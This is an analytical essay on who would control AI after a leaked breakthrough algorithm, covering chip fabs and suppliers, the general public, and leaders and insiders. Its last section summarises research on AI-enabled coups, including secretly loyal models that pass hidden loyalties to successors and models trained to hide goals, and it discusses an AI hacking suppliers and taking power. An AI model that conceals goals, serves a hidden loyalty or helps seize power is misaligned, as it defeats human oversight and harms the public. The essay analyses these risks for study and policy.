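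Advance orders matter far more than either. Customers have already reserved most of what the fabs will make in the next year, and Nvidia says its supply agreements run to the end of the decade. If fabs had promised 90% of their output and kept their promises, then with the three-month delay they could choose the owners of only about 5% of the AI computing power running a year after the breakthrough. A fab that wanted more would have to break its contracts. By the tenth year it would have had time to renegotiate them all, and if its rivals had still not improved, it could demand almost any terms.

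### What a fab could do with a customer's design

The post argues that a fab might beat the designers because the fab "has all the blueprints!!", whereas Nvidia has none of TSMC's. This is true of the layout, a file designers send the fab that describes the shapes to print in each layer of a chip. TSMC could use Nvidia's layout to print exact copies, but it does not receive the more readable description from which Nvidia's engineers produced the layout, or most of the tests they used to check it. The post suggests that a fab might "slightly tweak the design" to avoid a lawsuit, but this would be hard with the layout alone, much as it is hard to revise a program without its source code.

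The fab also doesn't receive the source code of the software that makes the chip useful. Exact copies of an Nvidia chip would probably run the programs that Nvidia gives its customers, but Nvidia could stop the updates and sue. The post's author expects a determined fab to accept the cost of going to court. The scenario's AI might also write replacement software, as it might for any rival of Nvidia. TSMC wouldn't start from nothing in chip design, since it owns about a third of Global Unichip, a Taiwanese firm that designs chips for other companies.

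Copying Nvidia's B200 would be very profitable for TSMC. Nvidia gives up $28,600 of profit on each B200 it keeps instead of selling, but TSMC earns none of that profit, so it would not lose it by keeping a copy. For each copy, TSMC would give up the roughly $2,000 it charges for the dies and packaging, and spend about $4,400 on memory and everything else. It would get a $35,000 chip for about $6,400. This would be a real discount of the kind the post describes, but TSMC can get it only by taking another company's design.

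It would then lose its customers as soon as they could go elsewhere. Wei says TSMC wins business through technology, manufacturing and customer trust. The company could lawfully take a good part of Nvidia's profit by raising its prices, but so far it has been restrained. Wei told investors that he would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because his customers could not survive it. In Emerson's terms, TSMC has a lot of power that it does not use. Its restraint may also be shrewd, since a very high price would give Nvidia and Google a reason to pay to help Samsung or Intel improve.

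### What fabs depend on

A fab buys machines, materials and electricity from others, and several of its suppliers are nearly as hard to replace as TSMC itself.

ASML, the only seller of extreme ultraviolet machines, delivered fewer than fifty of them in 2024. Each machine needs regular servicing and spare parts. A plant in San Diego makes the machines' light source, which gives the US government a say in where ASML may sell them. For now, TSMC does not expect a shortage of machines to slow its expansion, because it plans with its toolmakers years in advance.

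SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of the fastest memory. Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of the cost of AI chip components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, which was well above TSMC's. If margins are a fair guide to scarcity, memory is currently a tighter bottleneck than TSMC's fabs. Memory makers run fabs too, so this could support the case for fabs in general, but it weakens the case for any one company taking control alone, because TSMC could keep every die it made and still need to buy memory from SK Hynix.

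TSMC does its own packaging, but Wei says capacity is so tight that it limits his customers' growth, and that he would welcome a rival method meeting some of the demand. A few American firms, chiefly Synopsys and Cadence, supply the software engineers use to design chips. The US government restricted sales of this software to China in May 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. If TSMC wanted to design its own AI chips, the US government could restrict sales of the software to TSMC too.

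Taiwan's electricity is the least secure of these inputs. The island imports more than 90% of its energy, mostly by sea, and generates over 40% of its electricity from gas. In 2025 it stored only enough liquefied gas for about eleven days, so a blockade could stop the fabs without damaging them.

### Whether a superintelligence could work round a supplier

Some forecasters who expect AI to become superintelligent very quickly think that none of these suppliers could hold out against a company that had such an AI. If ASML refused to sell that company chipmaking machines, the company's AI could hack ASML and copy the technical data. The company could also buy ASML or bribe its engineers and directors. Or it could pay ASML's suppliers enough to serve it instead, then build the machines itself, perhaps within six months. ASML is close to the hardest case in the economy, so if these methods work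 on ASML, they should work on almost any company.

Sceptics have good answers to parts of this. Companies like ASML already expect spies, so they keep their most sensitive data on computers with no internet connection, and much of what they know is only in their engineers' heads. ASML's factories also took many years of its suppliers' output to build up. A newcomer might use the parts far more efficiently and still need many months to collect them. In those months a second developer could reach the same level of AI, and ASML could wait and sell to that one.

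The disagreement is mostly over how long the leading developer would stay ahead. A developer that stayed years ahead, perhaps by sabotaging its rivals, could probably dictate terms to ASML and TSMC. If its lead lasted six months, the suppliers could play it off against the next developer. The leaked-method scenario is much closer to the second case, because many buyers would have the algorithm at once and bid for the same machines. This helps suppliers in the first year but may hurt them over ten, since each buyer could put its AI to work on replacing them. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, but human engineers did all of that work.

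### Taking a fab by force

The post's author thinks that TSMC "might be able to say no" to an army, partly because soldiers would not know how to run a fab. In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said of a possible Chinese invasion that nobody could control TSMC by force, because its factories depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC could disable the chipmaking machines remotely if China invaded. The companies have not demonstrated this in public. Even if they couldn't, the machines would fail before long without ASML's engineers and spare parts.

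All this makes a fab a poor prize for an invader who needs its chips. But refusing to make chips would give the fab almost no protection against an army that only wants to keep them from somebody else, since missiles or a blockade would be enough. In the Intelligence Rising war games, the side that was losing the AI race often used force in this way.

In 2025 the Dutch government took formal control of Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. On 30 September the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law that let him block or reverse the company's decisions for up to a year. He feared that its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put almost all of Wingtech's shares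 in Nexperia under a custodian.

China replied on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Nexperia made many of its wafers in Europe but packaged about 70% of its chips in China, so those chips could no longer leave the country. The Chinese subsidiary told its staff they could ignore instructions from Nijmegen, and headquarters stopped sending it wafers. Within weeks Honda had halted a factory in Mexico for lack of chips. China relaxed the ban in November, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order, though the court's measures against Zhang stayed in place.

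The minister had legal authority over the whole company, but each government controlled the part on its own soil, and neither part could supply carmakers properly without the other. TSMC could split in the same way. In 2025 the advanced AI chips it made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so an American president who seized the Arizona fab would have obtained wafers he could not use. TSMC now plans to build packaging plants in Arizona, and once they are running, a seizure would be much more useful.

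### American pressure on TSMC

The US government has used export controls to restrict whom TSMC supplies, without needing to seize anything. In May 2020 the Commerce Department barred chipmakers that used American technology, as all advanced fabs do, from making chips designed by the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. TSMC immediately stopped taking orders from Huawei, its second-largest customer with about 14% of its sales, and made its last deliveries to the company that September. TSMC also complied in November 2024 when the department, according to Reuters, told it by letter to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to other Chinese customers. The letter came after researchers found a TSMC die inside a Huawei processor.

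The American government has also influenced where TSMC builds. President Trump threatened heavy tariffs on Taiwanese chips, and in March 2025 TSMC's leader joined him at the White House to announce an extra $100 billion for Arizona. That September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that half of the chips America needs be made there. Taiwan's government rejected a fixed split, but in January 2026 it accepted a trade deal under which Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. In July TSMC added $100 billion to its plans, bringing the total for Arizona to $265 billion, and it is now looking at sites in Texas.

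It is hard to say how much of this is coercion. Wei attributes the latest expansion to demand from American customers, and North American companies did bring in 79% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter, 张 reports. A company might well build near such customers without any threats. The Huawei orders are a clearer case, since TSMC gave up a seventh of its business for no commercial reason. They are strong evidence against the post's claim that nobody has overwhelming leverage over a multinational fab. A multinational fab has to answer to more governments, and each of them can cut off something it needs.

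The Commerce Department refused some buyers indirectly by telling TSMC whom not to supply. After a breakthrough, it might also tell TSMC whom to supply first. The favoured buyers would probably be American companies or agencies, so this could decide who controlled most new deployments, even though TSMC would direct none of them.

### Samsung, Intel, SMIC and Terafab

Wei says that a customer who wants to change fabs has to learn the new fab's technology, make test chips and wait for capacity, which he thinks takes about five years. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his estimate fits his rivals' slow progress.

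Samsung is an unusual competitor because it makes both advanced logic chips and fast memory, and can package them together. It could in principle produce nearly a whole AI chip without TSMC or SK Hynix. In July 2025 Tesla agreed to pay it $16.5 billion to make AI chips, mostly at a new fab in Texas. But Samsung's record profits in 2026 come largely from memory, and its contract chipmaking business is about a tenth the size of TSMC's.

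Intel both designs and makes chips, and since August 2025 the US government has owned about 10% of it. AI companies have shown interest in one of its packaging methods. Intel is Washington's insurance against losing Taiwan's chip supply, though it would be a very incomplete replacement for several years.

SMIC, China's leading fab, makes AI chips for Huawei without extreme ultraviolet machines, which ASML may not sell to China. It has to print the finest layers in several passes on older equipment, which raises costs and spoils more chips. China is still far behind in computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre. Only about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, and that includes imported chips. Reuters reported in December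 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but that it had yet to make a working chip. People close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was a realistic date for one. If they are right, China could have its own supply of advanced chips, out of reach of American orders, well before the ten-year mark.

Elon Musk wants to make his own chips. At Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, he raised the idea of an enormous fab, Terafab, because he doubted that existing suppliers could make as many chips as his companies would need. By October 2026 TSMC was in talks with Terafab about using its capacity. Wei said that various arrangements for owning and running such a plant were possible but that TSMC must operate it, according to 张. The talks may come to nothing. If they succeed on Wei's terms, TSMC will have another factory to run and Musk will still depend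 on it, though his companies might gain a guaranteed share of the output. Since they also have a lab and data centres, they could use those chips for their own AI immediately.

Three or four serious fabs could exist ten years after the breakthrough. If they competed hard, chip buyers would keep most of the gains. The post treats this as the most serious weakness, and it is a real one ten years out, but TSMC would have little to fear from it in the first few years.

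### Fabs on the five criteria

TSMC knows a lot about demand for AI. It talks to the cloud companies that buy its customers' chips, and it checks the buildings, locations and racks of new data centres to make sure its chips won't sit in storage. It would see a rush of orders soon after a leak. But Wei also says that his customers are always ambitious and that their forecasts, added together, can't all be true. Because TSMC is used to discounting its customers' enthusiasm, it might also discount a real breakthrough.

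Fabs are slow to start anything new. A wafer of advanced chips spends months in the factory, and TSMC plans its capacity years ahead. TSMC could stop shipping chips overnight, but it has no large data centres of its own to run them in. Like Nvidia, it would do best to offer a cloud company scarce chips in exchange for machines that are already working.

TSMC has less reason to deploy AI itself than any other major candidate. It could use AI to run its factories and develop new processes, but this would take only a tiny fraction of the chips it makes. Since 1987 its whole business has depended on a promise not to compete with its customers. Unlike Nvidia, it does not invest in them either. When an analyst asked whether TSMC might finance AI companies, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that it was doing well without such arrangements. A general AI could suggest profitable projects, but only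 if someone at TSMC chose to ask. Samsung would find uses for AI more easily, because it already sells phones, televisions and household appliances and could put its own AI into all of them.

TSMC held $110 billion in cash and securities in June 2026, a large sum by ordinary standards but only about a ninth of what the world will spend on AI chips and data centres in a year. Its main resource is its production of new chips, which would matter far more ten years after the breakthrough than one year after.

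TSMC would be missed more than any other company. If it closed tomorrow, its customers would need at least five years to restore what it supplied, by Wei's own estimate. The post concludes too quickly that this makes fabs safe from coercion. A government that depends on TSMC has too much to lose by destroying it, but it can threaten to cut off the company's machines, software or customers while leaving the engineers to do their work, as Truman's commerce secretary left the managers in charge of the steel mills. Taiwan's government has the most direct power over TSMC, because most of its engineers live there.

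## The general public: many owners, customers and voters

The general public is the default answer in *could fabs own ai*, and the public's wealth gives that answer some support. American households are together worth more than $170 trillion, and the world still spends less than 1% of that each year on AI chips and data centres. People could turn their wealth and numbers into control by running their own copies of the AI, instructing rented copies, or owning and governing AI collectively.

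According to the post, the public's only advantage over fabs is that ordinary people have far more uses for AI than TSMC does, and people cannot replace or coerce a fab at all. That is true of individuals, but voters choose governments, and the American government has already made TSMC turn customers away.

### What fits in a home

A person who runs an AI on a machine at home controls it almost completely. No supplier can change the weights, and outsiders could stop the machine only with a power cut or a police raid. The main obstacle to running a model at home is fitting its weights in a chip's fast memory, which is necessary for it to run at a useful speed.

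Mistral AI's open-weight model Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion weights, which take up 2,100 GB at two bytes each. An owner can round every weight to one of sixteen values, which needs only half a byte per weight. This shrinks the model to 525 GB but makes it somewhat less accurate. The best gaming cards hold 32 GB, so the model would need seventeen of them. At Nvidia's 2025 list price of $2,000 each, the cards would cost $34,000. At full load they would draw almost ten kilowatts, several times what a household socket supplies.

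Professional cards are more practical. Mascorro (2025), in *Building a16z's Personal AI Workstation*, describes a machine with four Nvidia cards and promises its owner "complete control over your environment". Each card has 96 GB of memory, so Mistral's model would need six, which would cost around $50,000 in total. A hospital or law firm could afford that, but very few households could.

An AI that learned as it ran might need far more memory. Today's standard training method stores about 16 bytes for each weight it updates, which comes to 16,800 GB for a model of this size. The scenario's algorithm might need less, but nobody knows how much less.

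### Whether one gaming card could be enough

Today's models may be a poor guide to how much hardware a better algorithm would need. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that one gaming graphics card would probably be plenty to run a human-level AI at human speed.

Byrnes bases his argument on the brain. Its synapses, the connections between neurons, pass on perhaps 10<sup>14</sup> signals a second, so he treats 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second as a very conservative upper limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, can do about 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, but Byrnes thinks it holds no more than about 100 billion bits (12.5 GB) of learned information, which would fit in the card's 24 GB of memory.

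Several commenters think the essay underestimates the hardware required. One points out that a graphics card reaches its top speed only on dense blocks of numbers, whereas the brain's connections are sparse. Reading the data for 100 trillion synapses from memory fast enough would take about a hundred such cards. Another, an engineer who works on AI chips, calculates that 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, at one byte per connection, would need 68,000 GB of memory. He estimates that a suitable cluster would cost perhaps $50 million.

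Byrnes replies that a programmer wouldn't have to copy the brain connection by connection. If a fact is useful in a thousand different calculations, the brain may need a thousand synapses for it, while a computer can store it once and look it up each time. He suspects that counting synapses overstates the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

| What the machine has to hold | Memory | 32 GB cards |
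|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI, on Byrnes's estimate | 12.5 GB | 1 |
| Mistral Large 4, half a byte per weight | 525 GB | 17 |
| Mistral Large 4, two bytes per weight | 2,100 GB | 66 |
| Mistral Large 4 while learning, by today's method | 16,800 GB | 525 |
| A copy of every connection in the brain | 68,000 GB | 2,125 |

Nobody has built the AI in the first row, so Byrnes's estimate remains speculative. But small models have improved quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on one gaming graphics card matched the best models from six to twelve months earlier, at least on standard tests.

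If Byrnes is right, millions of people could run a human-level AI within weeks of a leak, and no government could find them all. They still wouldn't have most of the power, even if they ran most of the copies. The scenario assumes that more chips bring more intelligence, so a company with a million chips could run a million such AIs, or a smaller number of much more capable ones. A few such companies might control most of what AI could do.

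Cheap hardware could also favour whoever moved first. *Foom & Doom 1*, a later essay by Byrnes, describes an old scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, using very little computing power. By the time most people had heard of the method, it might be too late for them to compete.

If the larger estimates are right, running a capable copy will remain a business for organisations, and most people will have to rent.

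### How much AI people run themselves

The public's devices add up to a lot of computing power. Apple rates the AI processor in its iPhone 15 Pro at 35 trillion operations a second, and an H100 does nearly 2,000 trillion simple operations a second. About 900 million such phones would therefore match the 16 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025. But phones have little memory, small batteries and slow connections to each other, so nobody could combine them into anything like a data centre. Apple also chooses and updates the AI model built into the iPhone, so the phone's owner doesn't control that model.

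Figures for the use of open-weight models vary with who is counted. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, found that about a third of its traffic went to open-weight models in late 2025. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that open-weight models made up 11% of American companies' use, down from 19% a year earlier. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to try new models, and Menlo has invested in Anthropic, whose models are closed. Neither figure includes the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT directly, so open-weight models' share of all AI use is probably lower than a third.

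Most of OpenRouter's open-weight traffic also runs in commercial data centres. Customers have some protection because they can move a model to another host if theirs raises its price, but the host still controls the machine. There is no reliable count of AI use on people's own computers, because programs that run offline don't send usage data. Such use is probably a small fraction of the total, since suitable hardware is expensive.

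### Instructions to a rented AI

About a billion people give ChatGPT tasks, so the public would already have a good deal of control over AI if control meant choosing its everyday tasks.

By the post's stricter test, the supplier has control, because its contract with a consumer hardly binds it. The standard terms let the supplier change or withdraw the model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o and protested loudly, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. In February 2026 OpenAI removed the model again despite protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

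The users had some influence while many of them were angry at the same time and could cancel their subscriptions. They had no right to the model, and they couldn't run it elsewhere because OpenAI had not released the weights. A bank with its own lawyers can negotiate a longer notice period, but a person paying $20 a month has to accept the standard terms.

A user also instructs only the copies working for him. Suppose a lab told every copy of its model to favour one candidate before an election. A billion users could still get the recipes and homework help they asked for, with a slight political bias added that most would have no way to notice.

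After a leak, customers would have more sellers to choose from, which should improve their terms. But they would also depend on chip owners continuing to rent out their chips, which the owners would do only as long as renting to customers paid better than their other options.

### Proposals for a public share

In 2026 people who agree on little else proposed that the public own part of the AI companies. In April OpenAI suggested a "Public Wealth Fund", which would invest in AI and could pay its returns to citizens. In early June Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, called for the government to take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Days later President Trump described an arrangement in which the public "becomes a partner with the companies" (Deutscher 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Trump said he and Sanders weren't that far apart on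 economics.

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in talks to give the US government a 5% stake in the company. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Sam Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to do the same. Hindustan Times reports that the shares might go into a fund modelled on Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays every resident a yearly dividend. Anthropic preferred a "digital dividend" funded by taxes on AI companies. In the autumn, Trump was asked whether the government would take shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and he said "I might".

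The 5% stake in OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, or roughly $125 for each American. Hill and Menke estimate in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that 5% of six companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, would be worth about $800 billion, or around $2,350 a person. If the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, each American would get about $94 annually. That payment could be much larger if the scenario's algorithm made these companies far more valuable.

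Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) asks how the public would receive the money, and who would bear the loss if AI shares fell. The government's stake in Intel shows how large the swings can be. The government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company in August 2025, and the stake's value later rose as high as $61 billion, then fell to roughly $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

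### Whether a dividend brings a say

The government has made a lot of money on its Intel shares but gained very little formal say in the company. The deal brought no board seat, as CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes, and the government promised to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. Trump had more influence over Intel before the government owned any shares, when he called for its chief executive to resign and, days later, the chief executive agreed to hand over the stake.

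The government's stake in U.S. Steel is a single "golden share", which lets it veto some of the company's decisions, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In September 2025 the administration used its position to stop the company from ending production at a plant in Illinois. A golden share in an AI lab would similarly give the government only the power to block decisions, which could include selling the lab's weights or moving abroad.

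Even the 50% stake Sanders proposes might not give the public control if the government bought ordinary shares. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). All shares of that class together carry 49.9% of the votes on general matters (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*), so half of them would carry about 25%. The founders and the company's trust would keep their current powers. Sanders also wants government seats on the boards, which would require a law overriding these arrangements.

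A dividend could make the public less willing to restrain AI companies. Alaska pays residents a dividend from its oil fund, and in 1999, 83% of voters opposed letting the state spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. The vote gave them a say over the money but not over how the companies drilled, and anyone who benefits from oil revenue has a reason to want more drilling. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the labs may want public stakes partly as insurance against regulation.

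Norway's sovereign wealth fund, worth about $2.2 trillion, votes its shares and sells its stakes in companies that break its ethical rules. In November 2025, however, Norway's parliament gave up some of this influence to protect the fund's returns. It suspended new exclusions after the finance minister warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest technology companies.

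The public could also build its own AI. In 2025, Swiss public universities trained a model called Apertus on a national supercomputer and released its weights, though it was well behind the leading models. *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) objects that public AI projects still depend on private data centres and that the best AI researchers cost far more than a public employer usually pays. Private labs depend on outside suppliers too, so the first objection doesn't rule out public AI. The cost of researchers would be less of a problem after a leak than it is today, because the design would be free and already close to optimal. But officials would direct a public AI, so citizens would control it only as well as they control those officials.

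### Polls and the November elections

Four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules for AI even if they slow development, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that treats AI as a major risk to humanity. It also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Respondents give up nothing by answering, so polls like these show which way people lean but not how many would change their vote over AI.

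Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. They took about 255 of the 435 House seats, according to Mesa's (2026) *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Voters' main concerns were the economy, health care and the war with Iran, according to a survey in News India Times' *Voters punish Trump with historic swing to Democrats; Ramaswamy defeated in Ohio*. 80,000 Hours guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the swing to Democrats, but its effect is hard to separate from those of the other issues.

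Data centres had a more visible effect. Mint's *US midterm election results* reports that anger about them hurt Senator Jon Husted, who lost his seat in Ohio, and that the governor-elect of Texas wants to pause new ones until the state has stronger rules. Candidates backed by big donors didn't always win. Elon Musk gave $158 million to a group backing the losing Senate candidate in Texas, according to Bangladesh Chronicle's *US midterm results*.

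Turning the result into law will be difficult. Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reports that he has promised to veto the Democrats' bills. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 35 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Even without a veto-proof majority, Congress can add AI measures to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill, and it can make company staff testify under oath. 80,000 Hours thinks these methods could achieve a lot but would not slow the race between the labs enough.

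Voters can also act locally. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centres, counted $98 billion in American projects that local opponents helped block or delay between late March and June 2025. But companies can often build elsewhere, and blocking new data centres doesn't affect existing ones, which would matter most in the first year after a breakthrough.

How soon voters could respond also depends on the electoral calendar. A new Congress takes office every second January, so if the breakthrough came at a random time, the chance of a new Congress within a year would be only 50%. Ten years would bring five new Congresses and two or three presidential inaugurations. Voters could change the law many times by then, provided that whoever gained control in the meantime still held fair elections.

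### The public on the five criteria

Some hobbyists and independent programmers would notice a leaked method within hours, because they follow AI research closely. Most people would hear of it only when a product appeared. They can adopt a useful product very quickly, as they did with ChatGPT, but doing so mostly strengthens the company that sells it.

An individual with a suitable computer could start running a copy of the AI in an evening, faster than any government or fab could act. A population acting together is much slower, since it has to agree on a demand, elect people who support it and wait for them to pass a law.

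The general public has at least as many uses for AI as any other candidate for control. People want help with illness, work, children, lawsuits and loneliness, and they would think of new uses as AI became cheaper. But their aims conflict, and a billion people with different aims don't form a single actor that could direct most of the AI.

The public's wealth is enormous, but much of it is in houses and pensions. Fund managers usually cast the shareholder votes that come with pension savings. Even people with cash would have trouble buying chips at first, because large companies would already have reserved most of the next year's supply. Over ten years, households could buy many more chips, if one or a few cards were enough to run a capable AI.

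Companies and governments now depend on the public, in Emerson's terms, because it does most of the work, pays the taxes and buys the products, and nobody could replace it. They therefore have to take some account of ordinary people. A very general AI would weaken that dependence. A government that could tax a few AI companies and police its cities with machines would need its citizens much less. The public may therefore have more power one year after the breakthrough than ten years after.

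The public's main weakness is that its members struggle to act together, a problem the economist Mancur Olson analysed in 1965. Suppose a law would transfer $34 billion a year from six AI companies to 340 million Americans. Each company would lose more than $5 billion a year and would spend millions on lobbyists to prevent it. Each citizen would gain $100 a year, even without writing a letter or going to a meeting. Most would reasonably do nothing, and the law might fail even though almost everyone wanted it. Unions, parties and consumer groups exist partly to solve this problem, but they take years to build, and few yet make AI their main concern.

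## Leaders, insiders and the AI system itself

Each of the six candidates is an organisation or a group, but particular people make its decisions, such as a chief executive, a president or a board. Hundreds or thousands of others then carry out those decisions or refuse to. A very capable AI could do the work of those others, which might change who inside an organisation has control. The AI could also act in ways that nobody in the organisation chose.

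### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that this need spreads power through a society, because people can refuse orders they think are wrong. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Sometimes a few battalions were enough if the rest of the army stayed out, but the plotters had to win those battalions over. In established democracies almost nobody attempts a coup, because soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

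A leader with AI that could fully replace soldiers, officials and engineers would not need to persuade anyone. The report considers systems far beyond today's, which would surpass the top human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design and could control robots that do physical work. It estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies, if each were as efficient as a human brain. The copies may well be less efficient than that, but a leader would need only enough of them to replace the people who could refuse to cooperate.

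### Loyal AI, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

An AI workforce might openly obey one leader. Suppose an army buys robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival state, and the maker trains them to follow both the law and the president. If nobody has specified what they should do when the two conflict, they may carry out an illegal order. The president could ask for their obedience without planning a coup, and the request would sound reasonable because he is the lawful commander.

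An AI might also serve someone in secret. A chief executive whose AI systems had replaced most of his engineers could tell them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, one of which might eventually run weapons for the army. Researchers have trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but so far such deception is basic and easy to discover. Building in a secret loyalty would become easier as AI replaced the colleagues who might notice, but Forethought concedes that it would be very difficult to do to a prominent model today.

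A few people might keep the most powerful AI to themselves. Labs already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they have good reasons to restrict access to dangerous abilities further. Those restrictions might not bind the chief executive, or a head of state who cited national security. If AI were improving very quickly, a few months' head start could bring a large advantage in hacking or political strategy. Outside auditors with weaker AI might also be unable to find hidden loyalties in the more powerful systems.

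If the algorithm in the LessWrong post leaked, exclusive access would be harder to keep, since anyone with enough chips could build a comparable system. But a leak would do little to prevent systems from being openly loyal to one person, because an army could build its own with the leaked method and still make it obey one general. The effect on hidden loyalties is less clear. A buyer could avoid a lab's model by building its own, but an auditor who approved a system in January could not vouch for what it had learned by June.

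### Who is best placed, and what might stop them

Forethought thinks the leaders of top AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to stage such a coup. The head of a lab controls how its models are trained and so has the best chance of hiding a loyalty in them, but has no troops. A head of state often has lawful authority over an army but needs other people to build and deploy the machines. A lab could probably hand most of its office work to AI within a year of the breakthrough, while an army would take much longer to replace its soldiers. Lab heads therefore seem more dangerous than heads of state one year after the breakthrough, but less dangerous after ten years.

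The report proposes a safeguard for each main route to power:

| Route to power | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Military AI obeys one person | Divide command so that nobody can direct enough of it to stage a coup |
| Military AI has a hidden loyalty | Use several independent suppliers, and train AI to refuse to insert loyalties |
| A small group hacks military AI | Use the best cyber AI to strengthen defences before deploying such weapons widely |
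| A company or an official builds weapons in secret | Require government oversight of weapons research that uses AI |
| A head of state removes the checks on his power | Forbid government AI to serve partisan interests |

Labs would enforce the rules with technical measures. They would record how their own staff used powerful models, protect the weights even from senior executives, and let outside auditors examine the training data and code for signs of a hidden loyalty. They would also share their AI's abilities with several independent parties, including legislators, so that no small group was far ahead of everyone else.

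A determined leader might abolish these safeguards. The report responds that others would resist, that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms by itself, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon makes the point about suppliers' terms look weak, because the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic when the terms restricted what it wanted to do. Such terms offer little protection if the customer can find a supplier that leaves them out, so they would probably have to be required by law.

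### Objections to the coup argument

Some critics doubt that warning leaders about coups would make them share power. A president who took the danger seriously might put his own allies in charge of the labs so that any coup would favour his side. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union supported friendly dictators abroad, although they had reason to doubt the dictators' loyalty.

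Others argue that a human dictatorship could be the lesser evil if it prevented AI from taking power for itself. Suppose a dictatorship would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. If the race to build AI had a 30% chance of ending in an AI takeover, and a coup would end the race safely, the race would destroy 30% of the future's value in expectation, compared with 10% for the coup. On these invented numbers, preventing the coup would make the expected outcome worse.

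The weak point is the assumption that a coup would end the race safely. The plotter would have to give AI systems enormous power with few people to supervise them, since most people would oppose him. If the systems still handed power back to him, they were probably fairly trustworthy already, and the race was less dangerous than assumed. A coup in one country also would not end a close race with another. Many of the safeguards, especially audits for hidden goals, would also help against an AI that wanted power for itself.

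A different response is to give AI good values of its own, so that it refuses to help any would-be dictator. Its behavior would then depend less on the character of whoever gave the orders. But the AI would have to judge for itself which orders were legitimate, and if it judged badly, people might be unable to correct it.

### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's board learned that its legal authority gave it little power without the staff's cooperation. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision. The other two were Altman and the chair, Greg Brockman, who resigned from the company that day. OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a company, so its directors had a duty to pursue a charitable mission instead of serving investors, and no shareholder could overrule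 them.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat, and it learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. However, it owned the data centres OpenAI used and had a licence to OpenAI's models. On 20 November its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he was one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a mostly new board.

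Altman had lost the board's vote and held no significant stake in OpenAI, but most of the people who could make its models work wanted to work for him. The board could choose who ran the company but couldn't make its staff stay. Microsoft made their threat to leave believable by offering them jobs, and it had the chips they would need. If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman, they might have been left with the model weights and almost nobody to improve them.

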